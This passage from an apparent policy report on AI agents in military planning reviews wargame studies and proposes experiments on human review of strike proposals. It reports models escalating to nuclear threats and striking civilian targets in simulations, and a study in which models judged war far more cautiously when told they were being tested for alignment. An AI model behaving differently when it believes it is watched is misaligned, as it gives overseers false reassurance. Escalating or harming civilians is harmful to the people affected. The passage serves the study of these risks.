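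In Payne's games, models sometimes noticed a danger but did not account for it in their forecasts. This may be more relevant to targeting than the nuclear attacks. In one game, Claude wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. It then predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike, which is more serious. Predictive targeting is one of Agent Network's intended uses, and an agent that uses an enemy's recent habits to forecast its moves could make the same kind of error. A human analyst could too, and Payne did not compare the models with people.

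### Dramatic prompts and adapted models

A staff officer's request is usually much less dramatic than the prompts in these studies, such as Touchent's scripted escalation. If dramatic prompts make models more aggressive, the published rates are higher than we should expect in everyday military work.

But an artificial test can also make a model look too cautious. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) described a possible war to 20 models, stating only whether the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost were low or high. The models rated their willingness to start the war at 20.7 out of 100 on average. When Chupilkin added a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values, the overall average fell to 7.3, and each model's own average fell too.

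The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because success and public support had less effect on the models. The effect of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin's sentence was unusually direct, and the version without it was still an experiment, so the result doesn't show how models behave in military use. But a test that looks like a safety test can give false reassurance, so military testers should write requests that look like the ones staff send.

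Armed forces also adapt the models they buy. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how much a small change can do. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each setting:

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
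| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Nuclear attacks disappeared with the last of these prompts. This is good evidence that the rates in Rivera and colleagues' study would not apply unchanged to a carefully configured system. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals. A commander could reject a setting that avoided escalation by giving up too much. Some escalation also remained by the end of the game under every setting.

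If an instruction of under 50 words can make a model calmer, an instruction to keep up pressure on the enemy might make it more aggressive. Drinkall thinks the risks could plausibly survive retraining for military use, because developers find it hard to remove a model's learned habits. Scale AI, a data and software company, built its military planning model, Defense Llama, from Meta's Llama 3. A model from the same family, Llama 3.1, struck civilian targets most often in Drinkall's simulations. That is a good reason to run the same test on Defense Llama, though it doesn't show that Defense Llama would do the same.

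Nobody can yet predict which adaptations will work, because the cause of the escalation is unclear. It could be the training data, the instructions or the rules of the game. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame with AI players, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that researchers should identify the cause.

### Escalation from small automatic actions

Software that doesn't set national strategy can still make a crisis worse. Suppose two countries' ships and drones are watching each other in a narrow strait. One side's air defence system shoots down a drone that came too close. That side's targeting agent sends two drones to search for the launch site, and its cyber agent blocks network traffic from the other country. Each action follows approved rules, but together they may look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

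The risk of a misunderstanding grows with the number of such actions. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like the start of an attack, and the chances were independent, 500 actions in a day would give about a 39 percent chance of at least one misunderstanding. (These rates are invented too.) Nobody would have chosen to escalate, and the responsible officers might not know about each other's systems.

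CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars". In a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which is some evidence that the fear is justified. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate. A wargame can show how such a crisis might unfold, but not how likely it is. The danger comes largely from speed and automatic responses, so removing the language models would not remove it.

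According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), an autonomous system in a proxy war could misidentify a target or attack a great power's own forces. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that such an incident would escalate: governments can deny their involvement, Cold War rivals stepped back from dangerous crises, and AI might improve early warning. All three depend on people having time to act. In the strait, a rule that pauses automatic actions after the first shot would give both governments some of that time.

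### An experiment that removes the approval step

The most useful experiment would give the same agent and the same simulated battle to many teams of real military staff, and vary only what the staff can do:

| Version | What the staff have | When a strike goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Their usual tools | When staff propose and approve it |
| Full review | The original imagery, contact with a drone operator, and 20 minutes | When staff approve the agent's proposal |
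| Hurried review | The agent's summary and 15 seconds | When staff approve the agent's proposal |
| No approval | No power to stop it | As soon as the agent proposes it |

The organisers would know what every target really was. They would plant some unrelated errors and some with a shared cause, and every strike would change the battlefield and the agent's records. This would also let them measure how much uncorrected errors worsen later proposals, which the formula leaves out.

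If hurried review led to nearly as many wrong strikes as no approval, simulations of models acting alone would be a fair guide to systems with a hurried reviewer. If full review prevented nine-tenths of the wrong strikes, the case for these systems would be strong, but only for forces that keep enough staff and time for full review. The version without an agent would show whether either arrangement is safer than what armed forces did before.

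Some of this research already exists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared future officers at the US Military Academy with members of the public of similar age and education, as they identified targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that researchers recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork in the second DASH trial. Richard and colleagues call testing human supervision a research priority.

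The experiment would have to be large. If staff met 20 wrong proposals and caught ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent. Measuring it to within five percentage points would take around 400 wrong proposals, or a total of 20,000 proposals if 2 percent were wrong. Organisers could shrink that total by planting errors more often, but reviewers who find one every few minutes will look harder than they would in a war. Spreading the work over many teams and long shifts would be better.

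A later round could set two teams against each other, each with its own automatic air defence and cyber agents, to test whether small actions escalate a crisis. Neither round could reproduce the fear of a real attack or the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone. Staff who know that researchers are watching will probably check more carefully than they would weeks into a war, so a low catch rate would be more convincing than a high one.
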